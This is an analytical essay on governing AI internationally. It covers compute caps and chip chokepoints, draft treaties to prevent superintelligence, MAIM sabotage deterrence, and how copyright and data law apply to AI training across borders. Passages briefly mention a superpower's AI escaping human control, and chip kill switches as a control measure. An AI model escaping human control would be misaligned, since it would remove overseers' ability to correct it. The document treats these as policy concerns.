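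If China refused a cap, these states could withhold more than they already do. Withholding memory chips is probably their strongest remaining option. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Netherlands could also stop servicing the older machines that Chinese factories use.

But China already has a lot of chips. By Epoch's estimate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or around 105,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for a 10^26 run in four weeks. Cutting off supply would keep China's total down, which helps if the total is what matters, but it would not stop China from breaking a 10^26 cap.

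The same is even more true of the United States. If Taiwan stopped shipping AI chips to American companies, the American stock of AI compute after one year might be 30% of what it would otherwise have been, since the world's stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Better methods would still let American companies do about three times as much as before with the chips they had, although they would have fewer spare chips for the experiments that produce such methods. Without the embargo, chips and methods together would let them do about ten times as much. The embargo would slow the United States considerably, but Colossus 2 could still finish a 10^26 run in two days.

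Taiwan is also very unlikely to try. It relies on American arms to deter a Chinese invasion, and TSMC relies on American software and spare parts. South Korea and Japan host American troops. Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's most advanced chip packaging and fast memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If TSMC and SK Hynix refused to sell to these four companies, they would have almost no other buyers for these products.

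The states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment depend less on China than on the United States, but restricting China would still hurt them. ASML would lose sales, Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, and China could restrict rare earths again. These states have nevertheless gone along with American controls on China for years, because the United States pressed them to and would have punished them for refusing. They would have no comparable protector if they acted against the United States.

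Their governments may also want to use their position to keep access to the best American models. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to find a place in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. After what happened in June, that is sensible advice for a Dutch or South Korean minister. But a government that promises steady supplies of memory or machines in return for that access can't easily threaten to stop those supplies because the United States has refused a cap.

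If one great power supported a cap and the other refused, the chokepoint states could add substantially to the supporter's leverage, especially if the supporter were the United States. If both refused, the chokepoint states seem unlikely to act, because they would be opposing their protector and one of their largest markets at once.

A small host such as Taiwan could prepare for a later agreement without confronting anyone. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Taiwan could require TSMC and the packaging companies to record each chip's serial number and first buyer. American customers might object to the paperwork, and the record would miss later resales. But inspectors would start with a count of the chips and the names of their first buyers.

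## How proposed AI treaties deal with outsiders

Governments have not negotiated a cap on AI training, but researchers have drafted several. Each draft has to deal with large states that have many AI chips and refuse to join, and with small states that shelter developers from the cap. Most of the drafts aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They differ mainly in who moves first: the United States and China together, the United States alone, or all the other countries. Others want no treaty and would rely on the threat of sabotage instead.

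### Washington and Beijing first

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an international halt. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country, because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two paused together without restricting other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

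Members would accept limits far below today's largest training runs:

- No new model may use more than 10^24 FLOP, and no further training of an existing model may use more than 10^23.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24.
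- Governments must stop research that would make training more efficient, since better methods would weaken the cap.

Under Article I, each member "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to prevent superintelligence in states that have not joined. Only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties".

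A separate version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would apply a presumption of approval to chip sales between members and a "presumption of denial" to sales to outsiders. Even advanced chips with no AI purpose could go to an outsider only with authorisation. All sales of chipmaking machines, including those between members, would need individual approval, because a buyer might later withdraw from the treaty and keep the machines.

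The ozone treaty let non-members trade freely if they kept to its limits, but this draft reserves the chips for members even if outsiders follow the rules. Scher and colleagues discuss one possible exception, Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

If denial fails, Article XII allows "Protective Actions":

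1. Except in emergencies, members first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
2. If credible evidence shows that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence or about to start, a member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force.
3. That member publishes a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
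4. Other members do not retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

A small holdout would face opposition from the two strongest economies, a worldwide chip embargo and the possibility of an air strike. It could avoid all of this by joining, which would also give it access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Few small states seem likely to refuse.

The draft constrains large states much less. If either the United States or China declines to join, there is no coalition to pressure it. If both join, each can block action against itself, such as a surprise inspection of its territory or a finding that it broke the rules, because the two of them initially make up the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. In the version on the book's website, the council has 15 members and approves inspections by majority, so no state could block one alone. The two-seat council is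 probably closer to what the United States and China would sign. To make up for the veto, Scher and colleagues let each of them run its own verification and receive all the information the coalition's technical staff collect.

A state must give twelve months' notice to leave, and during that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other states could force a small host to do this, but not the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and mention some stronger options. The two powers could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, make chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing a licence, or put important data centres in third countries. All of these would have to be in place before any state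 wanted to leave.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to reject one. It says that people who expect refusals are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death, and that the real odds are far worse. It adds that a leader who still disagreed would not want to test a coalition of great powers that believed their own survival was at stake.

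This works for small states if the great powers are convinced, but not if one of the great powers is the doubter. Scher and colleagues put the common expert estimate at around a 10% chance of extinction, and a government could accept that number and still take the risk. They admit that the political will does not exist and suggest starting with joint declarations, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, with binding limits only later. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would fit among the early steps.

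### Everyone else first

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* explains why other states might not want to wait. Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best system also improves fastest, so its lead grows until nobody can resist it. A middle power, a state with some influence but no chance of winning the race, can neither keep up nor make a superpower stop. It may have to ally itself with one and hope the winner respects its sovereignty, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

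The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed that middle powers combine to deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. They argue that relying on a superpower is a bad bet even for a loyal ally, because the ally has almost no influence over whether the superpower's AI escapes human control and kills everyone.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls this admirably honest about what such a plan would take, which is a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too polarised at home and control over it matters too much strategically.

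The fate of the shipping framework supports his argument, since the framework required far less of the United States than a ban on superintelligence would. The chokepoint states are also unlikely to back such a coalition by cutting off the United States, which protects them. Middle powers would have more success against small holdouts, but closing those havens would achieve little while the United States and China kept racing.

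Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggests a less confrontational strategy, in which middle powers accept that the large outsider will keep developing AI and try to get better terms from it. Forethought says they should build up their capacity in things powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, and that those with nuclear weapons should keep the ability to strike back. They might also ask the United States to put data centres where others could easily destroy them, such as in space, so that the United States could not safely break a deal. Later they would try to ensure that superintelligence refuses to crush them.

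In 2023, political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a milder rule, for civilian AI only. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether their regulators enforced agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that embody AI from uncertified ones, and might also stop selling them AI chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. If the United States finds that a country's safety oversight falls below international standards, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to American airports.

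For a small state that wants foreign customers, losing certification would be a serious penalty. But the import ban would be hard to apply because a shoe designed with an AI model looks like any other shoe. The ozone treaty's members dropped a similar proposed ban on products made with CFCs.

Large states are a harder problem for certification. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and rates countries on them. It has put the Cayman Islands, Panama and the United Arab Emirates on its public list of countries under closer monitoring. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for identifying the people behind companies, yet it has never put the United States on the list. An AI organisation that depended on American money, experts and markets would probably be as cautious towards the United States.

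### A lead first, then a treaty

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to stay ahead. With a large lead, it could use some of that time for safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Under this plan, the large outsider would sign because it could no longer win the race. Small states hardly matter to the plan because they would have little choice but to follow.

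Mahmood's objection was that treaties limiting two powers' strategic arms came when the sides were level. The longer record is more mixed:

| Agreement | Balance at the time | What the weaker side did |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States ahead of Japan | Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five of theirs, and gave notice in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946 | Only the United States had the bomb | The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own in 1949 |
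| Ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | The United States had about six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union signed; China, which had no bomb yet, refused |
| First strategic arms agreements, 1972 | Roughly level | The Soviet Union signed |

In return for Japan accepting fewer ships, the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which left Japan fairly safe in its own region. Even so, Japan stayed only until it thought it could do better alone. In 1963 the Soviet Union could already do terrible damage to the United States, and the test ban applied equally to both. The states that refused, the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963, would have given up the chance to build a bomb that a rival already knew how to make.

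A leader's offer may therefore matter more than the length of its lead. If the United States asked China to renounce superintelligence but kept its own, China would be in the Soviet Union's position in 1946. If both renounced it, the offer would look more like the test ban, but the United States would have raced for an advantage it planned to give up. Four cases can't prove much. Negotiators could at least estimate numbers of ships and warheads, but there is no agreed way to measure an AI lead.

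Getting the lead is also dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating if, as the racers assume, superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments know it. If rivals can steal the leader's research, the lead disappears. If they can't, they have good reason to attack before the leader finishes. A country could race without risking war only if its rivals had not grasped the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if the race was so close that each side expected to win. The first condition contradicts the racers' assumption that governments know the stakes, a project this large is hard to hide, and a close race leaves no time for safety work.

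Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner assumed the winner would want a safety regime. They see little sign that the current American administration wants one, and warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. They also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence yet, and if it isn't, an American sprint might start a race.

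Aschenbrenner's strongest point is that a leader only weeks ahead has too little time to stop and check its work, whatever its rival does. This supports having some lead, but it doesn't show that the other side will sign a treaty.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rival states to stop each other without signing anything. They argue that a state which saw a rival closing in on superintelligence would fear for its survival, whether or not the rival could control the result, and would therefore wreck the project. Each side holds back because it expects this. The paper calls the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

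The attacks could escalate step by step:

1. Spies learn where the project is and how it works.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training data or the model, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or the power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the cyberattacks would usually be enough. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots.

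MAIM treats a large outsider like any other power because it has no agreement for states to join. But Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists as actors who must not get advanced chips at all, and they propose tracking shipments and having chips report their location. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

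The standoff holds only if the rival recognises the danger, sees the project in time, is able to stop it and dares to try. Delaney treats these as separate claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival would recognise the danger or dare to act. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They accept that either country might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

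A rival could respond too late to stop a state that automates AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that full automation might fit ten years of progress into one. If the rival took three months to notice, confirm and decide, the leader would already have made as much progress as used to take two and a half years. A rival that understood this would want to strike early, on weaker evidence, which makes mistakes more likely.

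Katzke and Futerman agree that a race would invite attacks, but they think the danger to both sides is so great that fear of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty, without anyone having to strike.

### When states attacked nuclear programmes, and when they held back

Article XII and MAIM both rely on states being willing to attack. States have attacked nuclear programmes several times. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started running. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq then pursued a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that North Korea had helped to build. Syria denied that it was a reactor and did not strike back. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cites a newer precedent,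 the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

No country attacked China's nuclear programme, though Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling it in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China's bomb or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

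The United States held back from attacking China's nuclear sites even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack might have started a war with a country of about 700 million people that was still formally a Soviet ally. American officials were also unsure that they knew of every site, and State Department analysts thought a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance much.

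The ability to retaliate can also protect a state, whatever its size. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul, and the administration settled for a deal. The states that others bombed had little ability to retaliate.

If a rule meant to bind everyone depended on force, members could therefore impose it on weak states, while strong states would follow it only as long as they wanted to. Pakistan's complaint about "instruments of denial" would be hard to answer, and any holdout that noticed the pattern would look for a powerful protector or a weapon of its own.

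Article I would still remove an obstacle Kennedy faced in 1963, when he could not get Moscow to stand aside. Under its duty not to impede, parties would agree in advance to stand aside for action against any small holdout. But the duty could not make anyone bomb a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Osirak is also a warning about using force against small states, because a host that lost one large data centre might scatter its next project among clusters of 16 chips or fewer, which are too small for the draft's inspectors to monitor.

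### What inspections and payments can offer a rich state

Large states that can't be forced to join a treaty can be offered benefits for joining, as China and India were under the ozone treaty. Scher and Thiergart imagine a deal in which the richer state has to hold back. In their scenario, an American company working with its government builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war because it fears what comes next. The two governments agree that China may check that American development has slowed, and perhaps that China also gets the previous generation of models or a share of the profits. The United States gets only peace from the deal, because it already has the models and about 80% of the chips.

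Inspections can give a rich state confidence that its rival has stopped, which it cannot produce for itself. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, it would do better to wait.

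Inspections would not need to be perfect. In Katzke and Futerman's game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, since they write that a state should race if its rival does.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

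That low figure depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. If it is worth W, the required confidence is 1/(11 − W):

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |
| More than 10 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman set W low because they think even the winner would face war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. Trump, who wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", seems to set it much higher. Better inspections can change a government's estimate of p but not W, so a state that prefers winning to a truce will turn down even a perfectly verified one.

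Verification is also a bigger risk for a rich state, which has more to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance tends to expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman adopt this idea but think a ban on superintelligence could largely avoid the problem, since satellites can already see the largest data centres and governments could keep military AI in other buildings. The MIRI draft would require much more intrusive monitoring, with inspectors seeing all the training code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. It forbids copying, but American companies would still be showing Chinese officials the methods that keep them ahead.

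The usual rewards for joining also do little to attract the United States. Access to chips, older models and technical help is valuable to a small host country, but worth almost nothing to the United States, which supplies them. China could offer more, such as stopping its companies from publishing the weights of powerful models and helping to close havens that would ignore pressure from Washington alone. In return it would probably want the United States to lift its chip controls, which are one of the main reasons the American lead is as large as it is.

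## Training-data rules across borders

A cap on training runs relies on chips, which few factories make and inspectors can count. Rules about training data have nothing similar to rely on, because anyone can copy a news article without taking it from its owner and send the copy to a server on another continent in under a second.

Organizations in several countries helped make Stable Diffusion, the image generator that the London company Stability AI released in 2022. The American non-profit Common Crawl archives web pages, and the German non-profit LAION filtered that archive into lists of image links and captions. Researchers from a Munich university then trained the model remotely on Amazon computers that Stability had rented. According to the developers' notes, those computers were in the eastern United States and the training took about 150,000 chip-hours, or 256 chips running for 24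 days. A small host with 1,000 chips could do the same in about a week.

If a country restricts only training within its borders, a company can rent servers elsewhere and sell the finished model back into that country. For models small enough to train this way, leakage could come close to 1, meaning that nearly all the restricted training would move abroad. The largest models can be trained only where there are enough chips, so the laws of a few chip-rich states matter most for them.

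### Singapore and Israel

Training involves copying works onto a server, which infringes copyright unless an exception covers it. In *Location Is All You Need*, Rättzén (2024) describes how laws on this point differ considerably between the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, India and Israel.

Singapore already had a fair use rule modelled on the American one, under which a court weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. AI developers needed more certainty, according to Reed Smith's *Text and Data Mining in Singapore*, and after a consultation that began in 2016, parliament added a specific exception. Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", including for profit. A company must have lawful access to the work, so it can't bypass a paywall, and it may share its copies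 only to check results or for joint research. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and a website's terms of use cannot override the exception.

Israel has only an official opinion. In December 2022 its Justice Ministry advised that the country's fair use rule covers most training, except when a company trains only on one author's works to compete with that author. The opinion does not address the works a model produces, and it does not bind the courts, so a company that relied on it could still lose a lawsuit.

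### Japan and the United States

Japan's Article 30-4, in force since 2019, is about as generous as Singapore's rule. It allows any use of a work for a purpose other than enjoying the ideas or feelings expressed in it, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Training normally qualifies because its purpose is to extract statistical patterns. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said that the exception does not cover a company that trains on one illustrator's drawings so that its model will reproduce what is distinctive in them, and that it may not cover one that copies a database its owner sells for data analysis.

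In August 2025 the Japanese newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi each sued the American search company Perplexity, mainly over its use of their articles to answer questions. CEPA's *AI Boom or Copyright Doom* reports that opposition from copyright holders is nudging Japan and Singapore to encourage licensing deals, although the law in both countries still lets companies train without paying.

The United States has no exception written for AI, so judges decide case by case whether training is fair use. Three rulings in 2025 went in different directions:

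- Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had copied summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing search tool. Its product was not a generative model.
- Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.
- Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

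Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its library, which held more than seven million pirated books. That is about $3,000 for each of the roughly 500,000 books covered. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, calls this a new ceiling for what AI companies might owe, but the settlement doesn't limit what later cases could cost. It also gave Anthropic no licence for future training. For now, American law seems more likely to penalize companies for how they obtain data than for training on it. All three rulings came from trial judges, and other courts don't have to follow them.

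### Did training move to the small states?

*AI Training and Copyright Infringement* (Tech Policy Press) raises the idea that Singapore and Japan could become havens for AI training. Governments do think about competition. *Control and Compensation* (de la Durantaye, 2024) found that lawmakers had repeatedly cited other countries' laws when arguing for or against a change in their own.

It is much harder to find a large training run that went to a small state because of its copyright law. Singapore passed its copyright exception while it had stopped approving most new data centres, a pause that lasted from 2019 to 2022 because they used too much land and power. The data centres went to Johor in Malaysia, where the law has no exception written for AI training. Builders seem to have chosen sites for their land, electricity and chips. Israel has some well-regarded AI companies but hosts little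 of the world's compute.

Most AI compute is in the United States. American companies that believe fair use protects them at home have little reason to look for a haven, and a foreign company that rents American servers benefits from the same law. That is a strong reason to think the large states' law matters more than the small holdouts' law. But no public register records where companies train, so smaller developers could have moved unnoticed.

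Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, compared laws across several legal traditions and found an emerging equilibrium. Countries increasingly allow training without permission in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Sag and Yu give three reasons:

1. Copyright everywhere protects the way an author expresses an idea and leaves the idea itself free for anyone to use, and much of what a model takes from a text is closer to the second.
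2. Governments are competing in AI.
3. Countries that reform their law tend to copy moderate rules, in a "race to the middle".

The third reason is some evidence that companies have not been threatening to move their training to whichever state has the laxest rules, since tax havens produced something more like a race to the bottom. The evidence is indirect because Sag and Yu compared laws, not the locations of data centres. Sag had also argued to the US Copyright Office that the law should protect most AI training, so he may be inclined to see agreement. In October 2025, however, Australia's government ruled out an exception for AI companies.

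Small states have probably had more influence as examples than as competitors. A government that wants a reform can point to Singapore's statute, which any parliament can adapt, whereas American fair use depends on decades of court decisions. Competitive pressure comes from large states. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American ones lost fair use. OpenAI overstated the contrast, since China's 2023 rules tell developers to respect intellectual property, but no government could make the same argument about a country as small as Israel.

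### Rules tied to the place of training

Getty Images sued Stability AI in England, where Stability is based, over the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. British law allows copying for data analysis only in non-commercial research, so Getty had a strong case if the training had happened in Britain. Getty dropped its claim over the training at the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place there, according to the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

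Getty's remaining copyright argument was about imports. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an "infringing copy", and it counts an article made abroad as one if making it in Britain would have infringed. Getty said the model was such an article. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed in November 2025, for these reasons:

1. An electronic file can be an "article", so the law on imports is not limited to physical objects.
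2. An infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point, even if only briefly.
3. Training changes a model's weights, but both sides accepted that the weights of Stable Diffusion do not store the photographs.
4. The model is therefore not an infringing copy, however it was made.

Getty's barrister warned that companies could do the copying abroad and bring the trained models into Britain. The judge answered that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that is not itself a copy. Under her ruling, the British rule on training has almost no effect on a company that trains on rented servers elsewhere. As SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, she thought Getty might have a case in the country where the training took place, and Getty has a separate lawsuit in the United States.

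In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales gave Getty permission to appeal a month after its ruling, because no court had previously considered the question under appeal. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Even a win for Getty would leave a large gap, because it would cover companies that publish their weights but not those that keep their models on foreign servers. The judge also set out what would follow if she was wrong about the law. A person in Britain who downloads the model imports it, and there may have been millions of such downloads. But someone who uses the model through a website run from servers abroad imports nothing, because no copy reaches Britain.

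A week after the English ruling, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies, because users could retrieve them with simple prompts. The German music rights society GEMA had brought the case against OpenAI. The two rulings differ but are compatible, since nobody in the English case claimed that the model stored the photographs. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a country's copyright law could apply to some models trained abroad, as long as someone can show that those models memorised particular works.

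India's courts have tried another basis for applying national law, the place the data came from. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training ChatGPT on its articles. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal ruled that Indian law applied because the content was accessed from India, but that a research exemption protected OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe the judgment as India's first on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Although it won, OpenAI appealed, arguing that merely accessing content is not infringement and that Indian law does not extend to its foreign servers, as Business Standard reports in *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). The appeal was due for hearing on 5 December.

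It makes sense that OpenAI contested a finding that did it no harm in this case. If the finding stands, any Indian publisher could sue in India, and the research exemption might not survive an appeal. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, thinks licensing is unavoidable despite such defences. Tying the law to the source of the data also closes the loophole that defeated Getty, because a company can choose where it trains a model but not where a publisher works.

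### Rules tied to the market

The EU addresses the problem by regulating the sale of models. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, including for profit, unless the owner has opted out. Owners of online works must opt out in a machine-readable form. By itself, this rule has the same weakness as the British one, because it governs only copying in the EU.

Under Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, companies that put general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on the European market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Companies that publish their weights are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these two duties. Recital 106, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, says the copyright duty applies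 "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe from laxer rules elsewhere.

The duties began in August 2025 for new models, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine companies from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code, which commits it not to bypass paywalls and to keep known piracy sites out of its data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

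Whether companies comply with a rule like this depends on the size of the market. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in profit from a model, and leaving out every work whose owner has opted out would make the model a little worse and reduce that profit by 3%, or $300 million. If the EU brings in a fifth of the profit, the company gives up $300 million to keep $2 billion. If a country that brings in 0.5%, or $50 million, passed the same law, the company would leave that market. A small state therefore can't impose a strict market rule on its own, though it can offer a permissive training law to companies anywhere.

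Some lawyers argue that Recital 106 goes further than the Act's binding text, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. Article 53 requires companies to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If that law does not govern copying in Virginia, a company could argue that its policy need not cover that copying. Only the EU's courts can settle the matter. Others object that the EU is overriding choices that Japan or the United States made for their own territory. The EU can reply that it regulates the product, as it does with imported cars, and that any company may keep a non-compliant model off the European market.

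The duty also does little for an individual author. The Commission enforces it, so an author cannot use Article 53 to claim payment for training that took place in Virginia. Opt-outs are also incomplete in practice. A photographer can mark her own website but not the sites that have copied her pictures, and it is hard to remove the pictures' influence from a model already trained on them.

Rules about what a model produces are easier to apply across borders, because the infringing answer appears in the user's own country. An adviser to the EU's top court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces protected articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such advice does not bind the judges. Liability for answers also gives companies a reason to block close copies but little reason to pay for the material they train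 on.

### India's plan for a compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed letting any company train on any work it can lawfully access, with no right for owners to refuse. The company would pay a share of its revenue to a new central body, which would distribute the money to owners who had registered their works. The committee rejected both free exceptions and voluntary licensing, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) calls the plan probably the most comprehensive government attempt so far to arrange payment for such use, but objects that only copyright owners would benefit.

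The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large American technology companies, opposed the plan in its *Response to Working Paper* (2026). It mainly argues that copyright does not restrict companies from analysing works they can lawfully access, so they should not have to pay to do so. It also objects to basing the payment on worldwide revenue. If the rate were 1%, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, including $300 million from India, would owe $200 million, or two-thirds of its Indian revenue. If ten other countries copied the rule, the company would owe 11% of its worldwide revenue in total.

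CCIA predicts that developers would exclude Indian data, leaving models that know less about India, and would build their data centres in other countries, because a server in India could make them liable for payments on global sales. It also calls the plan a digital services tax in disguise, a pointed comparison given how the United States reacted to Canada's. CCIA's members would be paying, so it has good reason to stress the harm. But the problem is real, because India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets by users but not by revenue, and a levy that takes most of a company's Indian income makes a threat to leave more believable.

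The plan has since stalled. A second working paper was due in February 2026, but the committee had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Personal data and the American exception

Europe's rules on personal data have been a challenge for the United States, a large outsider, for more than 25 years. A company may send Europeans' data freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects them adequately. The EU's Court of Justice takes this to mean protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. American surveillance law lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data from American companies, and the United States has no general federal privacy law.

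Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, has twice persuaded the court that the arrangements for the United States fell short:

| Arrangement | Adopted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | Court struck it down in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | Court struck it down in July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | Lower court upheld it in September 2025; appeal followed |

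When no arrangement was in force, companies kept transferring data, mostly under standard contracts that regulators had approved. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers of this kind and gave it about five months to stop them. The Commission adopted the third arrangement two months later, so Meta never had to stop.

In return, US President Joe Biden ordered intelligence agencies in October 2022 to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that this body was neither independent nor a real court. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge on 3 September 2025. It judged American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider Trump's January 2025 removal of three members of the board that oversees these safeguards. Latombe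 appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. If he wins, the two sides will need a fourth arrangement, and the record suggests they would find one.

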